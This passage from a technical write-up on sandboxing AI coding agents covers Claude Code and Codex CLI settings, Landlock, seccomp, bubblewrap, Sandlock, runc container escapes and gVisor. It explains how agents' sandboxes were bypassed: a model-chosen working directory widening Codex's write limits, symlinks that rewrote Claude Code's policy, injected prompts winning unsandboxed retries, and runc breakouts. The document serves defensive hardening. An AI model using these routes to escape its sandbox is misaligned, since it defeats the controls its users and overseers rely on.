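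### Which limits are enforced

| Matter | By default | With a stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Writes by a sandboxed command | enforced | already enforced |
| Reads by a sandboxed command | almost no limit | `denyRead`: enforced for the listed paths |
| Direct network connections from the sandbox | enforced | already enforced |
| Choice of hosts through the proxy | advisory | strict allowlist: no new approvals, but still relies on the host name supplied |
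| Turning the sandbox on | advisory, left to the user | required by managed settings: enforced |
| Sandbox cannot start | advisory, permission checks only | `failIfUnavailable`: enforced |
| Retry outside the sandbox | advisory | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`: enforced |
| Excluded commands | advisory | no exclusions: enforced |
| Built-in file tools | advisory | whole process in a container or virtual machine: enforced |
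| Hooks and local MCP servers | full access | whole process in a container or virtual machine: enforced |
| Native Windows | advisory, permission checks only | WSL2 with the sandbox and seccomp filter, or a container: enforced |

Claude Code, not the kernel, applies `failIfUnavailable` and the ban on retries. They count as enforced here because Claude Code doesn't have to interpret a command to apply them, and a sandboxed command can't alter them. Both cover only shell commands, so neither stops a mod from starting a process outside the sandbox.

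### Compatibility and the case for strict settings

Anthropic makes the exceptions mainly for compatibility. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither does watchman, a file-watching program that some test tools use. On macOS, Git can't connect over SSH from inside, and several common command-line tools may fail to verify certificates. According to *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the retry exists so that such a failure doesn't end the task or force the user to switch sandboxing off. A developer whose tools keep failing may disable the sandbox for good.

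The other reason Anthropic gives is that a typical Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands, knows what a recursive deletion does, and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Such a person can probably judge a request to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic built the sandbox because skilled users had stopped reading the permission prompts. Retrying a command outside the sandbox gives the most consequential decision, whether to allow that, back to a prompt or a classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get a command to run unsandboxed. Expertise doesn't fully solve this either. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, points out that a person approves the command on the screen, such as a package installation, while the agent goes on to act on whatever follows from it. The sandbox also limits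 everything that the command starts.

For a machine with valuable credentials, the strict configuration begins with three settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

None of these restricts reading, so the user also has to block reads of the home directory. The Apache Magpie project has an automatic test that fails if the sandbox is off, if the home directory is missing from `denyRead`, or if somebody has made a credential directory readable again. Its set-up also displays a warning in the terminal whenever a session runs without the sandbox.

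The start-up setting causes little trouble on Linux and macOS, because the user only has to install the missing packages. Disabling retries is more disruptive, since some tools will then fail every time. A narrow exclusion for one of those tools is usually better than allowing retries for all of them, provided the user also checks any workspace file that controls what the tool does.

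## Codex CLI: a sandbox whose limits the agent could influence

Codex CLI sandboxes the model's commands by default, whereas Claude Code's sandbox has to be turned on. The operating system enforces Codex's limits. For part of 2025, commands could write outside the workspace even though the kernel applied Codex's sandbox policy correctly, because Codex had computed that policy from a directory the model supplied.

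### Sandbox mode and approval policy

Codex has two settings that are easy to confuse. The sandbox mode determines what a command is able to do, and the approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

| Sandbox mode | Limits |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace |
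| `danger-full-access` | none |

In `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work, the workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and the network is off unless the user enables it.

Codex also has three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. Under `never`, it doesn't ask.

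The operating system enforces the sandbox mode on each command and everything the command starts, but the approval policy is advisory. Under `untrusted`, Codex has to recognise a harmless command from its text. Under `on-request`, the user normally judges each request, but a setting passes eligible requests to a reviewer model instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and an action doesn't run if its review fails or times out.

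The effect of `never` depends on the sandbox mode. With `danger-full-access`, it removes every check except the model's own judgment. With `workspace-write`, it is rather strict, because if a command fails in the sandbox, Codex doesn't prompt the user, who might be tired and let it run outside. But users can also write rules that allow commands with a given prefix to run outside the sandbox, and these rules have the same weakness as Claude Code's excluded commands.

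*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and picks Codex as the fullest example of a safety layer, citing its policy rules, reviewer model and sandboxes for three operating systems. The paper describes how the agents are built but does not test whether the limits hold.

### A writable root chosen by the model

The model can specify a working directory for each command it sends to Codex. In a large project, for example, the tests for one part may have to start in that part's directory. The sandbox policy separately permits writing under a directory called the *writable root*. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could use the working directory supplied by the model as the writable root (CVE-2025-59532).

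Suppose Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop`, and the model makes this request (`touch` creates an empty file):

```
command           = "touch list.txt"
working directory = "/home/ana/photos"
```

In outline, the faulty step and its repair were:

```
# versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0
writable_root = working directory from the request    # /home/ana/photos

# version 0.39.0
writable_root = canonical path of the directory
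                where the user started the session    # /home/ana/shop
```

The old version configured the kernel to allow writes under `/home/ana/photos`, so the command created `list.txt` there. The command needed no oddly spelled path, symbolic link or race, and the kernel enforced the rule correctly.

Even without an attacker, a model that chose a parent directory for convenience would have inadvertently widened its own sandbox. An attacker could also have used prompt injection to choose the directory. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) says the fault enabled file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission, and rates its severity at 8.6.

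GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with the report and dates the advisory to 19 September 2025. Since the fix, starting a command in another directory no longer makes that directory writable. The Codex extension for code editors had the same fault, which version 0.4.12 fixed.

The block on network access stayed in place. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes the Linux version as using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. A seccomp filter that blocks network calls doesn't depend on a directory, so the model's choice of directory could not affect it. A command still could not send Ana's files anywhere directly, but it could change a file that another program would later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

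### Links that change the policy

A month earlier, JFrog, a software security company, had disclosed a fault involving symbolic links. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025), running Codex in `workspace-write` mode inside a malicious project could overwrite files elsewhere, because Codex followed links out of the working directory. For example, `summary.txt` in a cloned project might be a link to `/home/ana/list.txt`. Version 0.12.0 fixed the fault.

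A kernel rule that allowed writes only in the workspace would have stopped a sandboxed command from writing through that link. So either a part of Codex outside the kernel sandbox made the write, or Codex followed a link while working out which directory to allow. In the first case, the file tool outside the sandbox needs the protected lookup that `openat2` provides. In the second, the agent program has to set the permitted directory before it reads anything a project or command can change.

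Ashkenazi and Tsukerman demonstrated the policy version of this problem in Claude Code, which built a new sandbox profile for each command. Because sandbox rules apply to canonical paths, Claude Code first resolved the links in every allowed path. One allowed path was a temporary directory, and a sandboxed command could place a link at that path.

Suppose the policy allows writing to `/tmp/scratch`, and a command replaces `/tmp/scratch` with a link to `/home/ana/photos`. The sandbox profile for that command still blocks writes to the photos. But before the next command, the agent program resolves `/tmp/scratch` again and adds a rule that makes `/home/ana/photos` writable. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman showed that a link to a larger directory made everything beneath it writable.

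An agent program can prevent this by creating the temporary directory itself before the first command, recording its canonical path, and using that path in every later profile. If it has to resolve the path again, it should reject any result that differs from the recorded path.

Codex, in handling its working directory, and Claude Code, in handling its temporary directory, broke the same rule: a confined command must not be able to influence anything used to compute its policy. The rule covers the model's tool arguments, links in writable directories, settings files in the workspace, and any environment variable that a command can influence. It also covers the program that applies the policy. Codex looks for bubblewrap in the directories listed in `PATH`, but OpenAI excludes the current working directory from the search. Otherwise, a project could include its own program named `bwrap`, and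 Codex might use it to confine the project's commands.

### How Landlock attaches rules to directories

Until March 2026, Codex's default Linux sandbox relied on Landlock to enforce file limits. Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict its own access and that of every process it starts afterwards. It needs no administrator rights and no new file tree. To confine Ana's `make test`, a helper program would do roughly this:

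```
ruleset = create_ruleset(handled = read, execute, write,
                                   create, delete, truncate, ...)

top  = open directory "/"
add_rule(ruleset, beneath = top,  allow = read, execute)

shop = open directory "/home/ana/shop"
add_rule(ruleset, beneath = shop, allow = all handled actions)

set no_new_privs
restrict_self(ruleset)
start "make test"
```

The first call lists the actions that Landlock will deny unless a rule allows them. With one exception, Landlock does not restrict unlisted actions. Each rule then allows some of the listed actions beneath a directory. In the kernel documentation, *Landlock*, the feature's author Salaün (2026) explains that a rule identifies its directory by an open file descriptor.

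The path `/home/ana/shop` therefore matters only when the helper opens the directory. If Ana renames `shop` to `old-shop` while the tests are running, the rule stays with the renamed directory, and a new directory called `shop` doesn't inherit the permission. For the same reason, Landlock can't detect a wrong choice of directory. If it receives a descriptor for `/home/ana/photos`, as in the Codex fault, it makes the photos writable.

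When a command opens a file, the kernel resolves the path, including any links, and then looks for rules on the directories that contain the file. For `/home/ana/shop/notes/todo.txt`, it finds the rule on `shop` and allows writing. For `assets/captions.txt`, it follows the `assets` link to `/home/ana/photos`, where only the rule on the top directory applies. The command can therefore read that file but not write to it, whatever path it used.

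If a command could hard-link `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg` into the workspace, it might then write to the photo through the new name. Landlock blocks linking or moving a file into a directory where the command would gain access rights to it, but it can't undo a hard link that existed before the command started.

Every child process inherits the restrictions, and no process can remove them. A process can add another ruleset, called a layer, and the kernel then allows an action only if every layer allows it. For instance, a test program could give up its own network access without weakening the limits Codex set. The kernel accepts up to 16 layers.

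These limits don't cover all access. As with bubblewrap, a file that was already open remains usable. Landlock also doesn't restrict several system calls, including `chmod`, which changes permission bits, and `stat`, which reports a file's size and other details. A command confined only by Landlock couldn't edit Ana's photos but could make them readable by other users, which a read-only mount would prevent.

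### What each kernel version added

Landlock has grown in numbered interface versions. Linux man-pages' *Landlock* (2026) matches the first ten to kernel releases, though some distributions add newer features to older kernels:

| Version | Linux kernel | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | rules for moving and linking files between directories |
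| 3 | 6.2 | truncation, which shortens or empties a file |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections, by port number |
| 5 | 6.10 | control commands sent to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | signals to outside processes, and sockets without path names |
| 7 | 6.15 | control over the logging of refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | restricting all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | sockets with path names |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP traffic, by port number, and quieter logs |
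| 11 | after 7.2 | setting `no_new_privs` in the same call |
| 12 | after 7.2 | use of capabilities and namespaces |

Before version 3, Landlock could not deny truncation, so a command that was not allowed to write to `/home/ana/list.txt` could still empty it. Before version 2, moving a file between directories always failed, even inside a writable workspace, which could break ordinary build tools. Before version 9, Landlock could not block sockets with path names, so the D-Bus route out of the sandbox stayed open.

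Salaün recommends that programs check the Landlock version and enforce whatever the kernel supports. This is sensible for an image viewer that uses Landlock as extra protection, but if an agent's user relies on the sandbox, the same settings give weaker limits on an older kernel. The sample program in the documentation carries on without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. An agent program that does the same should at least tell the user that it is running without one.

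### A read-only directory inside a writable one

Landlock's rules have no equivalent of Seatbelt's final `deny` line. Suppose Ana wants the agent to write anywhere in `shop` except in `plans`:

```
/home/ana/shop          read and write
/home/ana/shop/plans    read
```

When a command writes to `plans/final.txt`, the kernel finds both rules. The rule on `plans` grants only reading, but the rule on `shop` grants writing, and the kernel allows the write if either rule in the ruleset grants it. *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* (Suess, 2025), a proposed kernel change, gives the same example with directories named `/a` and `/a/b`. Salaün (2024) confirmed on a mailing list that the permissions granted by the rules in a ruleset add up, while nested sandboxes can only restrict access further.

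A second layer doesn't really solve this. It would have to allow writing everywhere in `shop` except `plans`, but a rule on `shop` would again cover `plans`. The helper could instead write a separate rule for `notes` and every other neighbouring file or directory, but then a command could not save a new file directly in `shop`, because no rule would cover it.

Suess's proposed flag would make the kernel ignore permissions inherited from parent directories. In a December 2025 version, the kernel also blocks attempts to move any directory above the protected one. This stops a command from moving the parent directory away and putting its own version there, a variant of the renaming that got past Claude Code's checks.

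Suess posted the eighth version of the proposal in May 2026. The kernel documentation from October does not list the flag, so agent programs can't yet rely on it.

### What a seccomp filter can judge

Landlock controls access to objects such as files and ports, while seccomp controls which system calls a process may make. A process installs a small filter, which its children inherit, and the kernel runs the filter at each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, then allows or refuses the call.

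This works well when an argument is itself a number. For example, a program creates a network socket by calling `socket` with a number for the kind of address. A filter can compare that number with a list and refuse internet sockets, which blocks ordinary network connections.

A path doesn't fit in a numeric argument, so when `cat` opens `notes/list.txt`, it passes the memory address where the path begins. A seccomp filter can't read the path at that address. It could refuse every `open` call, but then almost no program would work.

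Linux can also pause a system call and notify a second process, the supervisor. The supervisor can read the path from the command's memory, but checking it there is still unsafe because the kernel reads the path again after the supervisor tells it to continue. If the supervisor approves `notes/list.txt`, another thread of the command can change the text to `../photos/list.txt` before the kernel rereads it, and the kernel will open that file. This check-to-use race can happen even if every directory on the disk stays the same.

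Landlock avoids the problem because the kernel applies Landlock's rules to the file it actually opens. A sandbox can use Landlock or mounts to restrict files, and seccomp to restrict system calls that can be filtered by number. Codex kept its seccomp network filter when it changed file sandboxes.

### Why Codex moved to bubblewrap

Codex treats some directories in the writable workspace, such as the one that holds its own settings, as protected paths that need to be read-only. A Landlock ruleset could not make that exception, but bubblewrap can mount the workspace as writable and then mount a protected directory over it as read-only.

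OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support (#9938)*, which introduced bubblewrap as an option, gives this as one of its reasons and also mentions a more uniform way to isolate files and finer network controls. The Linux code follows the same rules as the macOS sandbox, according to a comment in OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI (#10413)*.

Codex sorts overlapping rules so that the more specific one takes effect, which allows exceptions within exceptions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a project is writable, a directory inside it is inaccessible, and a directory inside that one is writable again.

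OpenAI made bubblewrap the default on 11 March 2026, and the change reached users in version 0.115.0. Landlock remains available as a fallback for policies that the older system can express, but users have to select it explicitly.

The move to bubblewrap caused compatibility problems. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, but Landlock does not. The first version of Microsoft's Linux subsystem, WSL1, can't create them, so Codex no longer supports it. Codex also began to fail on some Ubuntu machines after the release. OpenAI traced this to an Ubuntu security profile for bubblewrap, which denied the copy bundled with Codex the permissions it needed, although the copy installed by the system worked. Codex now prefers an installed copy and warns the user at start-up if there isn't one.

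Containers can also block the operations bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests making the container the outer limit and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. This is reasonable only if the container holds nothing the agent should not reach. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### Sandlock: returning to Landlock

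Sandlock, the research sandbox by Wang and Zheng, instead builds on Landlock and seccomp. It uses Landlock for limits set before a command starts, such as which directories are writable. A supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which host it tries to contact. Sandlock needs neither administrator rights nor user namespaces.

Wang and Zheng handle the memory race differently for different calls. They leave file access control to Landlock and omit path text from the events the supervisor uses to make decisions. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. Before a program embedding Sandlock inspects a new command's arguments, Sandlock stops every process that could change them in memory. If it can't stop them all, it refuses the command.

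Sandlock also refuses to start on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6, instead of enforcing only part of the policy. This excludes kernels older than Linux 6.12, unless a distribution has added the missing features.

Wang and Zheng give these start-up times:

| Mechanism | Start-up time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | measured |
| Bubblewrap | about 30 ms | feature comparison |
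| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | about 100 ms | feature comparison |
| gVisor, which puts a second kernel between a program and Linux | about 200 ms | feature comparison |
| Docker without administrator rights | about 300 ms | feature comparison |
| Docker with administrator rights | about 44 times Sandlock's time | measured |

The measured times are for running `echo`, which prints a line and exits. Wang and Zheng took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up, on a laptop-class AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time without a sandbox. Wang and Zheng don't explain how they obtained the other four figures, so the gap between Sandlock and bubblewrap is less certain than the gap between Sandlock and Docker.

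For a coding agent, the difference in startup time between Sandlock and bubblewrap is small. By these figures, fifty commands would take a total of 0.3 seconds to start under Sandlock, 1.5 seconds under bubblewrap and 15 seconds under Docker run without administrator rights. An agent program can reduce Docker's total startup time by keeping one container running for a whole session.

A sandbox can also slow a program after it starts. The database Redis ran at almost the same speed under Sandlock as without it, but at only about 76% of that speed under Docker. However, when Sandlock's supervisor had to handle each network message, the median time for a small message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay hardly matters for a call to a language model, which takes far longer.

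Sandlock can also hold back file changes until a command ends, then apply or discard them. If a clean-up command deletes everything in Ana's `notes` directory, her agent program can discard the deletion, which the ordinary workspace limit would have allowed. Sandlock can't take back anything a command has sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's limits with only ten fixed cases, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories. Sandlock allowed or refused each operation as its policy required, but the tests did not include attempts by an attacker to get around the sandbox. Wang and Zheng also ran `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` successfully once they had allowed the temporary directories these tools need.

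A program that embeds Sandlock can change the sandbox's policy while a command runs, for example by withdrawing network access when installation ends and the tests begin. A command can influence this decision by disguising the name of the program it starts, so Wang and Zheng don't treat the name as a security limit. The disguise may delay the tighter policy, but the Landlock and seccomp limits set at the start still apply.

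Wang and Zheng treat the Linux kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the agent program that embeds Sandlock as trusted. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing), local attackers who already have administrator rights, and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. Sandlock's limits on memory and the number of processes are meant for buggy programs, not determined attackers. For hostile programs from several customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead.

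## Containers and runc: path errors inside the isolation layer

When bubblewrap can't start, OpenAI suggests running Codex inside a container, and Anthropic recommends a container or virtual machine for the parts of Claude Code that its shell sandbox doesn't cover. A container can hold the whole agent program, including its file tools and MCP servers. But it relies on the same kernel features as bubblewrap, and the program that builds it has to resolve paths in a file tree that may come from a stranger.

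### What a container adds to namespaces

A container is a group of processes that run in their own namespaces on a file tree taken from an *image*. The image contains the system libraries, compilers and other programs that the processes need. Unlike Codex's bubblewrap sandbox, a container doesn't start with the host's disk, so Ana's files don't appear in it until somebody mounts them.

Docker, the best-known container system, can also cap memory, processor time and the number of processes through control groups, a kernel feature for sharing out resources. Processes usually run as root (user ID 0) inside the container, but Docker removes most of root's capabilities, including `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Its default seccomp profile blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

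Docker uses runc, a command-line program, to create and start containers. runc makes the namespaces, mounts the image, fills in `/dev` and `/proc`, applies resource limits, changes to the working directory and starts the program. On an ordinary installation, it does all this as root on the host. Like an agent's file tool running outside a sandbox, it therefore has more access than whoever set up the files and links it works on.

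### Which coding agents use containers

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source agents, five of which run their commands in Docker: SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus. All but OpenHands were built mainly to solve benchmark tasks without a user present. Containers suit that work because each task needs its own fixed set of software. A developer would first have to build an image containing the tools already installed on their laptop.

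In the July 2026 study by Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands uses Docker, while Gemini CLI, mini-SWE-agent and Hermes offer it as one of several choices. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no sandbox by default.

The studies disagree about some agents. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as running commands in the local shell and mini-SWE-agent as starting ordinary subprocesses. Barbaste and colleagues list OpenClaw as having no sandbox, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes one built on Docker. The studies looked at different versions, and an agent with an optional container can easily be classed as sandboxed or unsandboxed. Users of these agents should check whether the container is on.

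### What the mounts expose

Suppose Ana runs her agent in a container and mounts only the project. The option `-v` makes a bind mount, and `-w` sets the working directory:

```
docker run --rm -it \
    -v /home/ana/shop:/workspace \
    -w /workspace \
    agent-image
```

Her tools then complain that their settings and logins are missing, so she mounts her home directory instead:

```
docker run --rm -it \
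    -v /home/ana:/home/ana \
    -w /home/ana/shop \
    agent-image
```

| Item | Project mounted | Home directory mounted |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, including any passwords stored there | read and write | read and write |
| Photos, through the `assets` link | the link leads nowhere | read and write |
| Ana's other projects | absent | read and write |
| SSH key and cloud logins | absent | read and write |
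| Her shell's start-up file | absent | read and write |
| The rest of the host's disk | absent | absent |
| Network | open by default | open by default |
| Kernel | shared with the host | shared with the host |

The second container protects Ana's files less well than bubblewrap with the whole disk read-only. A command inside the container can read her key and send it elsewhere, and a clean-up that deletes `/home/ana` deletes the real directory.

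Permission bits don't help much here. On ordinary Docker, root in the container keeps the capability that overrides them, so it can open a mounted file that only Ana may read. Files it creates in the workspace belong to root on the host, so Ana may not be able to edit them.

Mounting a code directory read-only can still expose credentials. Anthropic warns that the directory may include `.env` files, package registry tokens and private keys, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* gives similar advice about extra directories, each of which increases what the agent can read or change.

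If an agent program builds the Docker command from a settings file, the choice of mounts becomes another path check. OpenClaw originally passed the mounts in its settings to Docker without looking at them, so anything able to change those settings could widen the container. It could even add the socket that controls Docker itself. The developers then added a list of blocked paths. Comparing each mount with the list isn't enough, as this example with harmless names shows:

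```
blocked:  /srv/plans

mount /srv/plans    # on the list
mount /srv          # not on the list, but contains /srv/plans
```

The new check therefore also refuses any parent of a blocked path. Links give some locations more than one path, so the blocklist has to include each of them, such as both `/run/docker.sock` and `/var/run/docker.sock`. As with protected file names, a list of permitted paths would be safer.

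### User-mapped and rootless containers

By default, root in a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host. Namespaces and dropped capabilities limit what container root can do, but a process that gets past them may have root access to the whole host.

A *user-mapped* container uses a user namespace to give root a different ID outside. An administrator turns this on for the whole Docker service with the setting `userns-remap`, which might produce this table:

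```
0   100000   65536
```

Root in the container is now user 100000 on the host, an ID that no account there uses, so an escaped process can't open Ana's private files or the administrator's. But user 100000 doesn't own Ana's project either, so the agent can't write to the workspace until she changes its permissions.

In a *rootless* container, the Docker service and runc also run without administrator rights on the host. The usual mapping makes the container's root user the same as Ana's account, which solves the problem with the workspace but also lets an escaped process read her SSH key. Rootless mode protects the operating system and other people's accounts, which matters a great deal on a shared server but less on Ana's laptop, where most of the files worth stealing are her own.

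### A host directory left open

In January 2024, runc's developers fixed CVE-2024-21626, which OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) rates at 8.6. runc had opened a directory on the host for its own use and did not close it soon enough. In outline:

```
host_dir = open a directory on the host
switch to the container's file tree
change to the working directory in the configuration
start the program              # host_dir closes here
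```

The configuration could name a working directory whose path led through the open descriptor, and in that case the third step put the new process in a host directory. Closing the descriptor afterwards did not help, because a process's working directory is a separate reference that stays valid. The process could then use `..` to climb the host's directory tree, as a process can after a careless `chroot`.

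After changing directory, runc 1.1.12 checks that the process is still inside the container. According to *runc* (Sarai, 2024), that check was not sufficient, because another form of the attack worked at the moment runc started the program. Before starting the program, runc therefore also closes every file descriptor it doesn't need. User namespaces reduced the damage from an escape but did not prevent one.

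The only workarounds were to run trusted images and never to use `runc exec`, which starts another process in a running container. This advice was hard for coding agents to follow, because most of the Docker-based agents in Rombaut's study start their commands this way, though OpenHands sends them to a server already running inside the container. If an agent program also lets the model choose each command's working directory, as Codex does outside Docker, the model controls the value that runc mishandled.

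### Mounts and writes that went to the wrong file

Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three more faults in November 2025. In each, runc used a path while preparing a container, and an attacker could change where the path led:

| Fault | What runc meant to do | What the attacker could redirect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | hide a kernel file by binding the container's `/dev/null` over it | `/dev/null`, by making it a link |
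| CVE-2025-52565 | bind the container's terminal device over `/dev/console` | the terminal device, by making it a link |
| CVE-2025-52881 | write a security label to a file in `/proc` | the path to that file |

By the time runc made these mounts, it had already called `pivot_root`, so a link could not lead directly to Ana's photos. But `/proc` contains settings for the whole kernel, which the container shares with the host. Write access to some of these settings is enough to crash the host or run a program on it with full privileges.

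CVE-2025-31133 also had a second form, which resembles the error handler in the MCP filesystem server. If an attacker deleted `/dev/null`, runc ignored the resulting error and left the kernel file visible. The code was meant to tolerate a missing file among those it had to hide, but it also tolerated a missing cover. The repair tells the two apart and checks what it is about to mount:

```
# before
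bind "/dev/null" over each file to hide
on "no such file": continue

# after
null = open "/dev/null"
if this fails, or null is not the real null device:
    stop
bind null over each file to hide      # skip files that don't exist
```

CVE-2025-52881 bypassed an earlier fix. After a similar fault in 2019, runc began checking that it was writing the container's security label to a genuine `/proc` file. An attacker could pass that check by redirecting the write to a different `/proc` file where it had no effect, so the container ran without its label. The attacker could also redirect the write to a dangerous kernel setting. Sarai says the developers knew this kind of attack was possible and were working on a broader defence when the reports arrived.

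The fixes took more than 20 patches, released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. They replace many uses of path strings with protected lookups, including `openat2`. At first, runc gave up after 32 attempts if a lookup kept failing because directories were being moved. In a stress test with programs constantly renaming files on all 16 cores of a laptop, up to about 3% of operations failed, and runc reported a possible attack. The released versions retry for longer, and more than 50,000 further tests produced no failures.

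All three attacks needed a container with custom mounts, so a user who runs only trusted images with ordinary settings was not exposed. But a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image, can also specify custom mounts. A coding agent that builds the Dockerfile in a newly cloned project may well start a container with such mounts.

The advisory's mitigations also distinguish user-mapped containers from rootless ones. For the two mount faults, mapping the container's root to a user other than the host's root is enough, because the kernel then refuses its writes to the sensitive files. Running as an ordinary user inside the container also works. In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself does the writing, so the mitigation is a rootless container, in which runc has no special privileges. LXC's developers, who maintain another container system, don't treat faults of this kind as vulnerabilities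 because they regard any container without a user namespace as insecure.

### The June 2026 fault

After these reports, runc's developers examined every write operation in the program and found no others that an attacker could misuse. The next fault was in code that deletes a file and creates links. Sarai (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-41579* that runc joined the image's path to a name under `/dev` and passed the result to the kernel as text. If the image's `/dev` was a symbolic link, the kernel followed it onto the host. Bubblewrap had the same fault in its own set-up, which the developers fixed two months later.

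The damage was small, with a severity of 3.3. runc could only delete a file named `ptmx` or create six links with fixed names and targets. The flaw affected Podman and containerd, two other container systems, but not Docker, which covers the image's `/dev` before runc uses it. runc 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 fix the flaw by opening the directory once and working from its descriptor. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* listed the development branch as fixed but the runc packages in bookworm and trixie as still vulnerable, so a recently updated machine could have the old code.

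### gVisor and the shared kernel

Even if runc had no bugs, its containers would still share the host's kernel, where one exploitable bug can be enough to escape. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities were published in 2026 up to about October. That count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug that might affect security, and many of these bugs can't be reached from a container. The article's main example, a bug that an AI system found, requires a network administration capability that Docker withholds by default.

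gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. Docker can start containers with gVisor's program, `runsc`, instead of runc. When `cat` calls `open` in such a container, gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry, an ordinary process that implements system calls, memory management and the other functions of a kernel. The Sentry makes some calls to the host itself, but gVisor's documentation stresses that it never simply passes on the container's calls. A command that takes over the Sentry is then in a process with its own mount and user namespaces and very few capabilities. The `/proc` files in the container belong to the Sentry as well, so changing a kernel setting there doesn't change the host's.

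The cost depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Anthropic gives these estimates, without saying how it measured them:

| Work | Cost under gVisor |
|---|---|
| Calculation | almost none |
| Simple system calls | about 2 times slower |
| Opening and closing many files | up to 10–200 times slower |

Coding agents often install packages and search projects, and both tasks open thousands of small files. In gVisor, a separate process called the Gofer originally handled every file operation on a mounted directory. The Sentry later gained direct access to the container's files, which made one call that reads file details more than twice as fast (gVisor, 2023). The developers caution against expecting the same gain in real programs. gVisor keeps changes to the image's own files in a temporary layer, but a mounted workspace has no such layer, so it makes sense to install large dependencies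 in the image.

When Claude runs code for claude.ai users, Anthropic uses gVisor to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last for one session, and has no access to the user's disk. Anthropic says gVisor has been dependable in this role, and that the failures were in components Anthropic had written itself. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report that Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

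gVisor does nothing about a careless mount. If Ana attaches her home directory, the Sentry will open her SSH key for any command that asks. gVisor's *Security Model* also warns that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable over the network.

### A hardened start command

The following command adapts Anthropic's example to run Ana's tests. Anthropic mounts the code read-only, for an agent that only analyses it, whereas Ana's agent has to write to the project:

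```
docker run --rm \
    --runtime=runsc \
    --user 1000:1000 \
    --cap-drop ALL \
    --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    --read-only \
    --tmpfs /tmp:size=200m,nosuid,noexec \
    --tmpfs /home/agent:size=200m,nosuid,noexec \
    --network none \
    --memory 4g \
    --cpus 2 \
    --pids-limit 200 \
    -v /home/ana/shop:/workspace \
    -v /home/ana/shop/plans:/workspace/plans:ro \
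    -w /workspace \
    agent-image make test
```

| Line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `--rm` | deletes the container afterwards, so nothing outside the workspace carries over to the next run |
| `--runtime=runsc` | uses gVisor in place of runc |
| `--user 1000:1000` | runs the command with Ana's ID, not as root |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | removes the capabilities that Docker would otherwise leave |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | stops setuid programs from restoring privileges |
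| `--read-only` | prevents changes to the image's files |
| `--tmpfs /tmp`, `--tmpfs /home/agent` | provide temporary space from which programs can't be started directly |
| `--network none` | removes all outside connections |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | stop a runaway command from exhausting the machine |
| `-v /home/ana/shop:/workspace` | mounts the project and nothing else from the home directory |
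| `-v .../plans:ro` | keeps one protected path read-only |
| `-w /workspace` | starts the command in the project |
| `agent-image make test` | names the image and the command |

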